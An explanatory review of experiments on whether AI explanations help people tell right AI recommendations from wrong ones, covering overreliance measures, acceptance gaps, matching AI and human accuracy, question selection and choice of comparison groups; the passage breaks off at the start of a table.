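# When AI explanations make people accept wrong recommendations, and how to design studies of checkability

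## How experiments with AI advice and explanations work

People tend to follow an AI system's answer more often when it comes with an explanation. In many experiments they did so whether the answer was right or wrong, so the explanations did little to help them catch the AI's mistakes and sometimes led them to miss more.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical result from 257 medical students making diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was correct and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong.

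Whether a study finds that explanations help or harm depends on the task, the explanation and how the researchers built the study. Much of the work on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, started from the idea that a person who can see the reasons for an answer will notice when the reasons are bad. People do this only sometimes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was much easier to check than the maze was to solve.

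### One trial, step by step

Nearly all of these experiments consist of many trials. In each trial, a case appears on a screen and the AI proposes an answer (the recommendation), sometimes followed by an explanation. A person (the judge) then makes a decision, and the researchers score it against the known correct answer.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a judge decides whether each of 50 book reviews is mostly positive or mostly negative. An AI called Marvin recommends one of the two answers and shows a confidence score. In one trial, Marvin wrongly recommends "positive" with 62.7% confidence. The review's most positive sentence is highlighted in the colour of the "positive" button. Because the confidence is low, the most negative sentence is highlighted too, as a counter-argument. In this version of the task, a researcher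 picked the sentences by hand. After clicking an answer, the judge learns immediately whether it was right and earns five cents if it was.

That error alone doesn't show that the explanation misled the judge, who might have misread the review anyway. Researchers therefore give another group of judges the same cases and recommendations without the explanation, which is called the recommendation-only condition. The difference between the groups is the effect of the explanation.

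### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is anything that supports or accounts for a recommendation and that the judge sees alongside it. In practice, explanations take several quite different forms.

Highlights and feature weights mark the parts of the input that influenced the model's output. They might appear as coloured words in a review, or as bars for age and prior arrests in a table about a defendant. Two popular methods produce them. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example with words deleted, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model whose weights show which words mattered. SHAP splits the prediction among the features by averaging how much each one changes the output when it is added to different combinations of the others. Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that such explanations only approximate the model's actual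 reasoning, because both methods work from outside the model after it has made its prediction.

Another kind of explanation shows similar past cases. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people a photograph of a skin spot, the AI's diagnosis of melanoma or harmless mole, and similar photographs. The similar photographs all had the same label as the AI's diagnosis, so when the AI mistook a mole for melanoma, people saw it alongside photographs of melanomas.

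A written rationale is an argument for the answer in ordinary sentences. For four-option questions from the US law school admission test, Bansal and colleagues condensed each explanation in a preparation book to at most two sentences. The book explained only the correct options, so they wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone and at the same length. Language models now generate such rationales on demand. In the skin study, a model-generated rationale for a false verdict of melanoma included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This is a real warning sign of melanoma and sounds sensible to a layperson.

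Reasoning traces are the long intermediate text that some language models generate before their final answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed some judges raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1 and others summaries of those traces, since the big AI companies usually display summaries. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that a trace is only loosely linked to how the model got its answer, even though it looks like a record of that process. They also cite evidence that a trace can be faulty when the answer is right, and sound when the answer is wrong.

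The same kind of explanation can be decisive in one task and nearly useless in another. Fok and Weld compare two uses of highlighting. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from one highlighted line in a trusted encyclopedia, but a highlighted line of praise doesn't show that a film review is positive, because the complaints may come later.

### Four outcomes and two rates

An AI answer is right or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes for every trial.

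| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI recommendation. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

Each row of the table gives a rate. Acceptance on right answers is the share of correct AI answers that judges accept, and acceptance on wrong answers is the share of incorrect ones they accept. The acceptance gap is the first rate minus the second. A gap of zero means judges cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If judges accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the gap is 30 points. If an explanation then raises those rates to 90% and 60%, judges accept more answers but are no better at telling right from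 wrong, because the gap is still 30 points.

Overall accuracy is an average of the two rates, weighted by how often the AI is right, so it can hide the harm from wrong recommendations. In the skin study, laypeople's overall accuracy rose by 7.7 points with written rationales and by 4.8 points with the AI's prediction alone, because the AI was right on ten of every twelve images. On the other two, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the rationales, the largest drop for any type of explanation, and by 14.6 points with the prediction alone.

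A rise in one rate with little change in the other does not by itself show that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while people overrode wrong advice at about the same rate without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%). But the statistical test found no difference between the effect of explanations when the advice was right and when it was wrong, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

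Fok and Weld object to scoring reliance by outcome. If a judge is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, deferring is the sensible policy, and it seems unfair to call the judge overreliant when the AI is occasionally wrong. They would rather ask whether the judge deferred when the AI was more likely to be right. They are correct that people shouldn't be blamed for bad luck. But their objection has less force when the question is whether an explanation helps judges find errors, because a wrong answer the judge accepts is an error the judge missed, even if accepting it was reasonable.

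### When there are more than two possible answers

When a task has only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing the right answer, but with more options a judge can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick a different wrong answer.

*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports deference to wrong advice separately from other errors, although in this case a person advises the AI. When a supposed medical student gave GPT-4o a wrong diagnosis, the model chose the correct answer 70.2% of the time, the student's wrong answer 5.9% of the time, and another wrong answer 23.9% of the time. Counting all the errors as deference would overstate it about fivefold.

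The problem also runs the other way. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations are so good that both of them can always tell when it is right. They accept those answers and solve the rest themselves:

- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%
- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

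Both have a perfect acceptance gap of 100 points, but their accuracy differs by 27 points, entirely because their own skill differs. Both also reach complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together score higher than either scores alone. Even a very inaccurate AI can improve a person's score if the person can recognise its correct answers.

Accuracy when the AI is wrong is a different measure from agreement with its wrong advice, and the difference can undermine a study's main conclusion. Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name a skin disease from a photograph, typing in free text. Unaided, their top diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, and Xu and colleagues concluded that physicians resist AI errors. But accuracy that low could hardly fall further. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis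 with the AI's wrong diagnosis would be overrelying on the AI, yet their score would stay the same.

The study's conclusion has some further support, as 320 medical students did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. However, the study measures deference by identifying participants who were right only where the AI was right. This pattern could mean that they trusted the AI too readily or that they weren't very good at dermatology.

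### Ruling on an answer instead of making a decision

All of these are decision studies, in which a judge decides a case and the AI's answer is advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), for instance, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answers. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

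In a checkability study, the judge sees a question and the AI's answer and decides only whether that answer is right. Checkability is how much the form of an AI output helps a judge accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Each group sees a different output format, such as a bare answer, an answer with a rationale, or an answer with arguments on both sides.

Palod and colleagues ran a study of this type with high-school graduates as judges. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems, which came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each judge assessed eight answers, four right and four wrong, in one of five formats, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

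| Output format | Acceptance on right answers | Acceptance on wrong answers | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

The study by Palod and colleagues is a good template, but its results can't be used to rank the explanation formats. They conclude that traces and one-sided rationales persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments really help. However, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so the gap between the two was as wide as with the two-sided format. Each format had only 25 judges, so each percentage is based on roughly 100 rulings. Even if the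 rulings were independent, chance could move the difference between two formats' gaps by nearly 20 points in either direction.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "error verifiability" for much the same property. In its experiment, 19 undergraduates judged whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students could mostly check the answers themselves, and seeing the model's justification did not improve their accuracy. They were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification.

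Computer scientists define checkability more strictly. In a prover–verifier game, one program writes solutions and another checks them. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines a prover as checkable if some verifier accepts its solution whenever that solution is correct (completeness) and never accepts an incorrect solution, whoever wrote it (soundness). For human judges, this would mean accepting 100% of right answers and 0% of wrong ones, a gap of 100 percentage points. No experiment with people can establish soundness, because soundness covers every possible wrong answer, including ones written to deceive, and a study samples only a handful.

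Most of the evidence about explanations still comes from decision studies, but it is also relevant to checkability. When there are two options, accepting a recommendation is equivalent to judging it correct. In both decision studies and checkability studies, the judge needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which the explanation may or may not provide.

When there are more than two options, a person can reasonably accept a recommendation that they think is probably wrong. Take a judge who thinks the recommended option is 40% likely to be right and each of the other three 20% likely. This judge should accept the recommendation in a decision study, because it is the best guess available, but should rule it wrong in a checkability study. People do behave like this. Of the participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed, 13% said they went with the AI when they could not decide.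 Raw acceptance rates from decision studies therefore should not be applied to checkability. The change that an explanation makes within one study is safer to apply, though not perfectly safe, since asking someone outright "is this answer right?" may itself make them look harder.

### Trust ratings are a poor substitute

Many studies also ask judges how much they trust the AI or how helpful they found the explanation. These ratings are easy to collect, but they don't measure reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows human factors research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and experiments have repeatedly found one without the other.

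In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a nurse-scheduling tool said they valued its explanations, but the explanations did not change how many recommendations they accepted. Eye tracking showed that users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which they would have needed to examine to check the advice. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked an AI's claims to evidence in scholarly papers lowered people's reported trust in the AI, but their reliance on it did not fall to match. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where it rose significantly once explanations appeared, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

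In the study by Palod and colleagues, judges rated the one-sided rationale helpful 83.0% of the time and the full trace only 56.5% of the time, even though the trace produced the wider acceptance gap. When judges found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and ruled correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they ruled correctly 66.7% of the time.

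## Setting the AI's accuracy close to the judges' own

The choice of questions in a study determines how often the AI is right and how often the judges would be right without help. In most early experiments on explanations, the AI was far better at the task than the people it advised. Anything that made those people follow the AI more often raised their scores, so researchers could mistake overreliance for improvement.

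### Why a much better AI hides the problem

Bansal and colleagues tabulated earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's performance. These are the ones with full figures:

| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, first study | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, second study | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
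| Income bracket | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition of meals | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Low blood oxygen in surgery | AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Loan defaults | Score rescaled from 0 (person) to 1 (AI) | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| House prices | Average error, lower is better | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row the person did better with the AI than without it, and the AI would have done better still without the person.

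A little arithmetic shows why such results say almost nothing about whether people can spot errors. Suppose a judge follows the AI on a random share *p* of the questions, without thinking about them, and answers the rest alone. If the judge alone is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, the judge's expected accuracy is:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *h* = *h* + *p* × (*a* − *h*)

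This judge never evaluates a recommendation, yet accuracy rises with *p* whenever the AI is more accurate than the judge working alone. The first row of the table uses numbers from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019). With those numbers, every ten extra percentage points of blind acceptance add 3.6 points of accuracy. A judge who blindly followed the AI on about two thirds of the reviews would score 75%, the same as the real participants.

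The real participants didn't follow the AI entirely blindly, since they accepted right predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones, but their total score doesn't show this. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, pointed out that every feature Lai and Tan added to the display made people accept more predictions, whether right or wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, later calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could have done in the same experiment by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's on each review. Even that decision-maker would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the researchers concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

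The same formula suggests a remedy, which is to make *a* equal to *h*. The last term then vanishes, and blind acceptance neither helps nor hurts. Total accuracy changes only if judges become better or worse at choosing when to follow the AI. The formula also shows why researchers value complementary performance so highly. Blind acceptance gives an expected accuracy between *a* and *h*, so it cannot be expected to lift a judge above both.

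Zhang and colleagues tried to get closer to this situation by giving people practice first. Their participants guessed from 1994 US census records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each attribute, such as age or occupation, the display showed how many people in ten with that attribute earned that much. This narrowed the gap, but people still reached only about 65% accuracy, compared with the AI's 75%. Bansal and colleagues considered that borderline at best.

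A much larger body of evidence shows that the results depend strongly on the relative skill of person and AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and compared each person–AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. It measured differences in standard deviations so that studies with different scores could be combined. The pair outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

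One of their examples is especially useful because the same research team ran both tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI raised accuracy more on the hotel reviews, by 14 points against 9, but people would have scored higher still on that task by copying every recommendation. On the bird photographs, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

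Many researchers still don't measure how well the AI does alone. The same three researchers' new meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171 of these effect sizes come with a score for the AI alone. On average, people did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. In those 171 cases, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

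The new analysis also found that explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone. But the formula predicts larger gains even if explanations merely make people follow a superior AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the association as exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

### What happened when people and AI were about equally good

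Bansal and colleagues wanted to remove the AI's advantage. They began with a pilot in which three groups of 50 online workers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. All groups saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. One group also saw highlighted words supporting the recommended answer, and another saw highlighted words for both answers.

Neither kind of highlighting changed overall accuracy. Highlighting only words that supported the recommended answer made people slightly more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The effect was weaker when the highlighted words supported both answers, perhaps because people noticed the case for the alternative.

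The main study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. For each task, the researchers first had 50 people work without an AI. These people scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers then chose 50 reviews of each type on which their AI was right 84% of the time, and 20 LSAT questions on which it was right 65% of the time. They left out reviews whose meaning was unclear. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model much older than today's, which they had trained separately for reviews and for logic questions.

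About 100 people took part in each of these conditions:

- **No AI:** people answered alone.
- **Confidence only:** people saw the recommendation and a confidence score.
- **One answer explained:** people also saw an explanation for the recommended answer.
- **Two answers explained:** people saw explanations for the AI's two most likely answers.
- **Adaptive:** people saw one explanation when the AI was confident and two when it wasn't.

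For the reviews, the LIME method picked the words to highlight. Participants in the pilot had complained about odd highlights, so the researchers added a second adaptive group with hand-picked phrases. For the LSAT, people wrote all the explanations because no automatic method of the time could write a decent argument.

The payment scheme was meant to discourage participants from copying the AI. On the reviews, they earned five cents per right answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. Someone who always clicked the AI's answer would score 84% and get neither bonus. The LSAT scheme was less strict. It paid 30 cents per right answer, plus bonuses of $1, $2 and $3 for reaching 30%, 50% and 85%, so someone who copied an AI with 65% accuracy still qualified for the $2 bonus and had to do better than the AI only to get the $3 one.

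On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone 84%, people shown the AI's confidence score 89%, and people who also saw an explanation for one answer 88%. The one-point difference between the last two groups was well within chance. In all three tasks, every group with AI advice outscored both people alone and the AI alone, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not improve accuracy significantly. Explaining two answers was no better than explaining one, and it made no difference whether a person or software chose the phrases.

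On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out in overall accuracy. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those reviews would offset a loss of about five points on the other eight.

This is strong evidence against the simple hope that a person who can see the AI's reasons will catch its mistakes. It does have some important limits:

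The evidence about errors comes from very few questions, because the AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 LSAT questions. With a hundred people per group, a study can estimate well how people respond to those errors, but adding more people wouldn't show how they would respond to other errors. If one of the eight reviews contained an unusually persuasive sentence, that review would still make up an eighth of the evidence about errors in its set.

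The confidence score was also a hard baseline to beat. On both sets of reviews, the researchers split the recommendations at the AI's median confidence, about 89%. The AI was right on 24 of 25 reviews above that level and 18 of 25 below it. A person could therefore do well without any explanation by following the AI when it was confident and answering alone otherwise. If such a person were right on 82% of the low-confidence beer reviews, the average for people working alone, their total would be (24 + 0.82 × 25) / 50, or 89%, the same as the confidence-only group's score. Some participants described using such a cutoff, usually between 80% and 100%.

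The study shows that explanations added nothing to an informative confidence score. It can't show how explanations compare with a recommendation alone, because every group that saw a recommendation also saw a score, an explanation or both.

Finally, the models and explanations are long out of date. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a 2026 LSAT experiment in which rationales from a current language model helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The 2021 results are best treated as an example of what can happen and how to design a study to detect it.

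### Why the adaptive explanations didn't help

The adaptive explanations were a sensible idea, because an AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, and that seems like the time to show people the case for another answer. In each set of reviews, seven of the eight wrong recommendations fell in the low-confidence half and so came with two explanations.

It led people to agree with the AI less often on low-confidence questions than when they saw only one answer explained. But their overall accuracy was no better than with the confidence score alone.

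Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. When the AI was confident and wrong, the single explanation gave people no reason to doubt it. When the AI was unsure, people might be suspicious of its answer but still had to work out the right one themselves.

The AI's accuracy on the reviews may be a further reason. Even in the low-confidence half, it was right 18 times out of 25. If the second explanation made people equally more doubtful about all of these recommendations, they would abandon more right answers than wrong ones. To improve the total, it had to make them doubt the seven wrong recommendations much more than the 18 right ones. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data and reached the related conclusion that most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting the AI on the wrong questions, and very little from accepting it too often overall.

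### The exception: book reviews

On book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people about five points more accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with showing only its confidence score.

To understand why, Bansal and colleagues looked at how well people without an AI had done on each review. Most people had found it easy to judge the reviews that the AI got wrong. People struggled with few of the book reviews that the AI got right, so its advice could help less. With the confidence score, people improved on their unaided accuracy by 2.2% on book reviews, compared with 20.1% on the LSAT.

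People seem to have noticed this, since they got feedback after every question. In a sample of their comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. One book-review participant had tried taking the AI's advice but "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". A beer-review participant said they started out alone, made several mistakes and then followed the AI every time.

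Bansal and colleagues think that people who saw the AI make obvious mistakes may have learned to distrust it, and so resisted the persuasive effect of its explanations. That could plausibly explain why explanations did no harm, but not why they helped, because people in the confidence-only group saw the same mistakes, received the same feedback, and had the same chance to become suspicious. The explanations must have contributed something themselves. Perhaps a highlighted line of praise looks absurd to someone who has just read a page of complaints. One participant wrote that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times" and that this made them cautious.

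The finding is also fragile. An average gain of five points over eight reviews could come from a single review that 40 more people in every hundred got right. Everyone judging a given set of reviews saw them in the same order, with feedback, so an obvious mistake early on could have changed how all of them treated the rest. Shuffling the order for each person would have removed that problem. Bansal and colleagues offer their account as one possibility and say that other differences between the tasks could matter.

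Even so, the averages don't show how the book reviews differed from the other set. People were about equally good at both kinds of review, and the AI was right on exactly 42 of 50 in each, so the two tasks were nearly identical by the standard of matched accuracy. Yet explanations reduced people's accuracy on the AI's errors in one task and raised it in the other.

### Equal averages can hide very different questions

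Suppose a person and an AI each get 84 of 100 questions right. If they miss the same 16, neither can correct the other and the best possible joint score is 84. If there is no overlap in the questions they miss, someone who always knew which of them to believe would get all 100.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures this with two quantities. The *opportunity* is the share of questions on which the person is right and the AI is wrong, and the *risk* is the share on which the person is wrong and the AI is right. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would score the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity. That score would exceed the better of the two individual scores by the smaller of the two quantities.

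The opportunity minus the risk always equals the person's accuracy minus the AI's. Matching the two accuracies therefore makes the opportunity and the risk equal, but not necessarily large. When the AI is far more accurate than the person, the opportunity has to be small. If the AI is right 87% of the time, as in the first hotel study, people can correct it on at most 13% of questions, or about 6.5% if they do no better than chance on those.

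Shi and colleagues measured both quantities with recent models on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a model is being deceptive or whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. They looked at more than forty existing test sets and dropped those on which the AI made too few mistakes. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The human answer was right 62.5% of the time, and the answer from the AI, a Sonnet model from Anthropic, was right 65.3% of the time. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so a perfect chooser would have scored 78.0%.

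That is a decent amount of room, but less than the averages might suggest. If human and AI errors had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347, or about 22%, but people and the AI tended to get the same questions wrong. The overlap also varied by subject. In tasks about deception, people were right relatively often where the AI was wrong, while in tasks about bias and fairness it was much more common for the AI to be right where people were wrong.

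Because the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, the study could show an effect that the hotel-review experiments could not. Some participants saw the AI's three most likely answers, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as the 62.5% for people working alone. But on questions the AI got wrong, accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. On questions the AI got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the help.

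This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, and Shi and colleagues say it does not establish cause. They also sorted the questions by the AI's answers in a separate test, which weren't always the answers participants saw. For some factual questions, the AI could search the web in the test but not when it was helping participants. Still, the pattern matches what Bansal and colleagues found on two of their three tasks, and Shi and colleagues used a much newer AI and thousands of questions instead of a few dozen.

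*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the skin studies, used an AI that was much more accurate than its judges. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and people 49.9%, and only 8.9% of questions were ones that people got right and the AI got wrong. On the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%.

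This appears to be complementary performance, with a ten-point improvement, but most of the gain came from people adopting right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the second increase could easily be due to chance. Outperforming both people alone and the AI alone is therefore not enough to show that people have become good at catching errors.

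### Measuring difficulty before choosing the questions

Researchers running a new study should measure how hard each question is for people without an AI before choosing which questions to use. Bansal and colleagues used the averages from their pilots to set the AI's accuracy, and examined the difficulty of individual questions afterwards, to explain an unexpected result.

The researcher starts with more questions than the study needs, collects the AI's answers to all of them, and has people from the intended group of judges answer them alone. This shows, for each question, whether the AI was right and what share of people were right. The researcher can then choose questions that bring the AI's overall accuracy close to the judges' and control which AI errors the judges will face.

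When the AI is wrong on a question that nearly everyone can answer unaided, judges can easily reject its recommendation, and an explanation has little left to improve. If almost nobody can answer the question unaided, a judge has little chance of catching the error unless the explanation reveals it. If a study includes only one of these types of error, the result will depend on which type it used. It is better to include errors on questions across a range of difficulty and to report whether the effect of the explanation changes with difficulty.

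The questions the AI gets right should cover a similar range of difficulty to those it gets wrong. Otherwise judges might reject wrong recommendations more often simply because those came with easier questions. Their acceptance gap would then reflect what they already knew, and the researcher could mistake it for skill at evaluating the AI's answers.

Measuring the difficulty of each question takes many people. If 50 people answer a question, the share who get it right will usually be within about 14 percentage points of the true share. With 25 people, the margin is about 20 points. Three people per question, as in the study by Shi and colleagues, are enough for an average over thousands of questions but far too few to sort individual questions into easy and hard.

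Choosing questions by their pilot scores can also mislead. Some questions look easy partly because the people who answered them in the pilot happened to do well, and those questions will look harder the next time. The main study therefore needs its own group without an AI, answering exactly the same questions as everyone else. In the beer reviews, for example, people scored 87% in the pilot and 82% in the main study, so an AI that had looked slightly worse than the judges turned out to be slightly better.

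The pilot should also use only people who would pass the study's entry test, because otherwise it would underestimate the judges' accuracy. Bansal and colleagues admitted only people who could correctly label four of six practice reviews, or correctly answer both practice LSAT questions.

The right accuracy to match depends on whether a group or an individual will make the decision. In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, majority votes were right 49.9% of the time and individuals 43.5%. If each judge works alone, as in most studies of explanations, the AI should match the individual figure, because matching the vote would put it more than six points ahead of the typical judge.

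Choosing questions is also a better way to control the AI's accuracy than editing its answers, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The 2026 LSAT experiment held GPT-5 at 60% accuracy this way, so participants saw only mistakes the model had really made. But selection can make confidence scores misleading. If a model is normally right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and a researcher picks out extra failures, fewer than 90% of those answers will be right in the study. Researchers who show confidence scores should check them again on the final set of questions.

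### When matching is the wrong goal

Choosing questions so that the AI is only about as accurate as the judges makes the experiment less like many real situations, since people often use AI because it is better than they are. A matched study can show whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but not how accurate they would be with the AI in everyday use, where following it nearly all the time might be the best policy.

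Bansal and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that complementary performance is easiest to see when the AI and the person are equally skilled. If explanations can't produce a benefit then, they say, a benefit will be even harder to show when the two are far apart in skill.

That argument is right about the room for improvement, but it leaves out the effort of checking. Matching leads researchers to choose questions that people can already answer fairly well, and on such questions reading an explanation may take as much work as finding the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of the reading tasks in earlier experiments, including those by Bansal and colleagues. Its maze experiments suggest that explanations could be most useful on questions that are very hard to answer but easy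 to check, and people working alone will score badly on those questions.

Checkability studies often need questions that the judges can't answer themselves. The school graduates in the experiment by Palod and colleagues mostly couldn't solve the science problems whose answers they judged, so it would have made little sense to match the AI's accuracy to theirs. A researcher can instead control the share of the AI's answers that are right. If half are right, a judge who accepts everything will rule correctly half the time, and so will a judge who rejects everything or flips a coin. Blind acceptance then gives no advantage, just as it gives none in a decision study where the person and the AI are equally accurate. If 80% of the answers are right, a judge who accepts everything scores 80%, so blind acceptance is an advantage again.

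## Choosing what to compare an explanation with

After choosing the questions, researchers have to decide what each group in the experiment will see. The same explanation can look like a large improvement when the people who saw it are compared with people working alone, but make no difference when they are compared with people who saw only the recommendation.

### Why people working alone are the wrong comparison

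Suppose three groups answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 80 of them.

| Group | Acceptance on right answers | Acceptance on wrong answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 60 |
| Recommendation only | 85% | 60% | 68 + 8 = 76 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 90% | 80% | 72 + 4 = 76 |

A researcher who ran only the first and last groups would find that AI with explanations raised accuracy by 16 points. The recommendation alone produced the whole gain. Adding the explanation made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the acceptance gap fell from 25 points to 10.

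This mistake is easy to make because recommendations strongly influence people even without an explanation. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health claims, cites earlier studies in which people tended to trust an algorithm's recommendations without being told how it worked.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) included all three groups. In the study, 300 online workers each judged 50 real cases. Half guessed whether a person in the US census had a high income, and half guessed whether a criminal defendant had reoffended. Within each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule listing a few facts about the person that almost always led the AI to the same prediction, whatever the other facts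 were.

On the census task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people who saw only the prediction did better than people working alone (p < 0.01), and so did people who also saw the explanation (p < 0.001). But when the researchers compared the two AI groups directly, they found no significant difference (p = 0.28), so the smaller p-value isn't evidence that the explanation helped. On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time and people alone about 64%, none of the groups differed significantly.

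Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could have made the "reasonable but flawed inference" that explanations improve decisions.

Their result doesn't prove that the explanations had no effect. Individual scores varied by around ten points, so with 50 people per group, chance alone could move the difference between two groups by about four points in either direction. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit of two or three points.

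It also shows why asking people what influenced them can't replace a comparison group. Of the people who had AI help and described their strategy, 80 said they used the facts of the case, without mentioning the AI, and only 16 said they mainly followed it. Yet people's accuracy closely tracked the accuracy of the predictions they happened to see.

A group without AI is still useful for measuring how hard the questions are, whether having the AI helps at all, and how often people would have agreed with its answer without seeing it. But participants in a checkability study need an answer to judge, so the natural baseline is a group that sees the answer without an explanation.

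### What each comparison isolates

The table below lists the main options. In each row, one group sees a recommendation and an explanation, and the comparison group sees something else.

| What the comparison group sees | What the difference measures |
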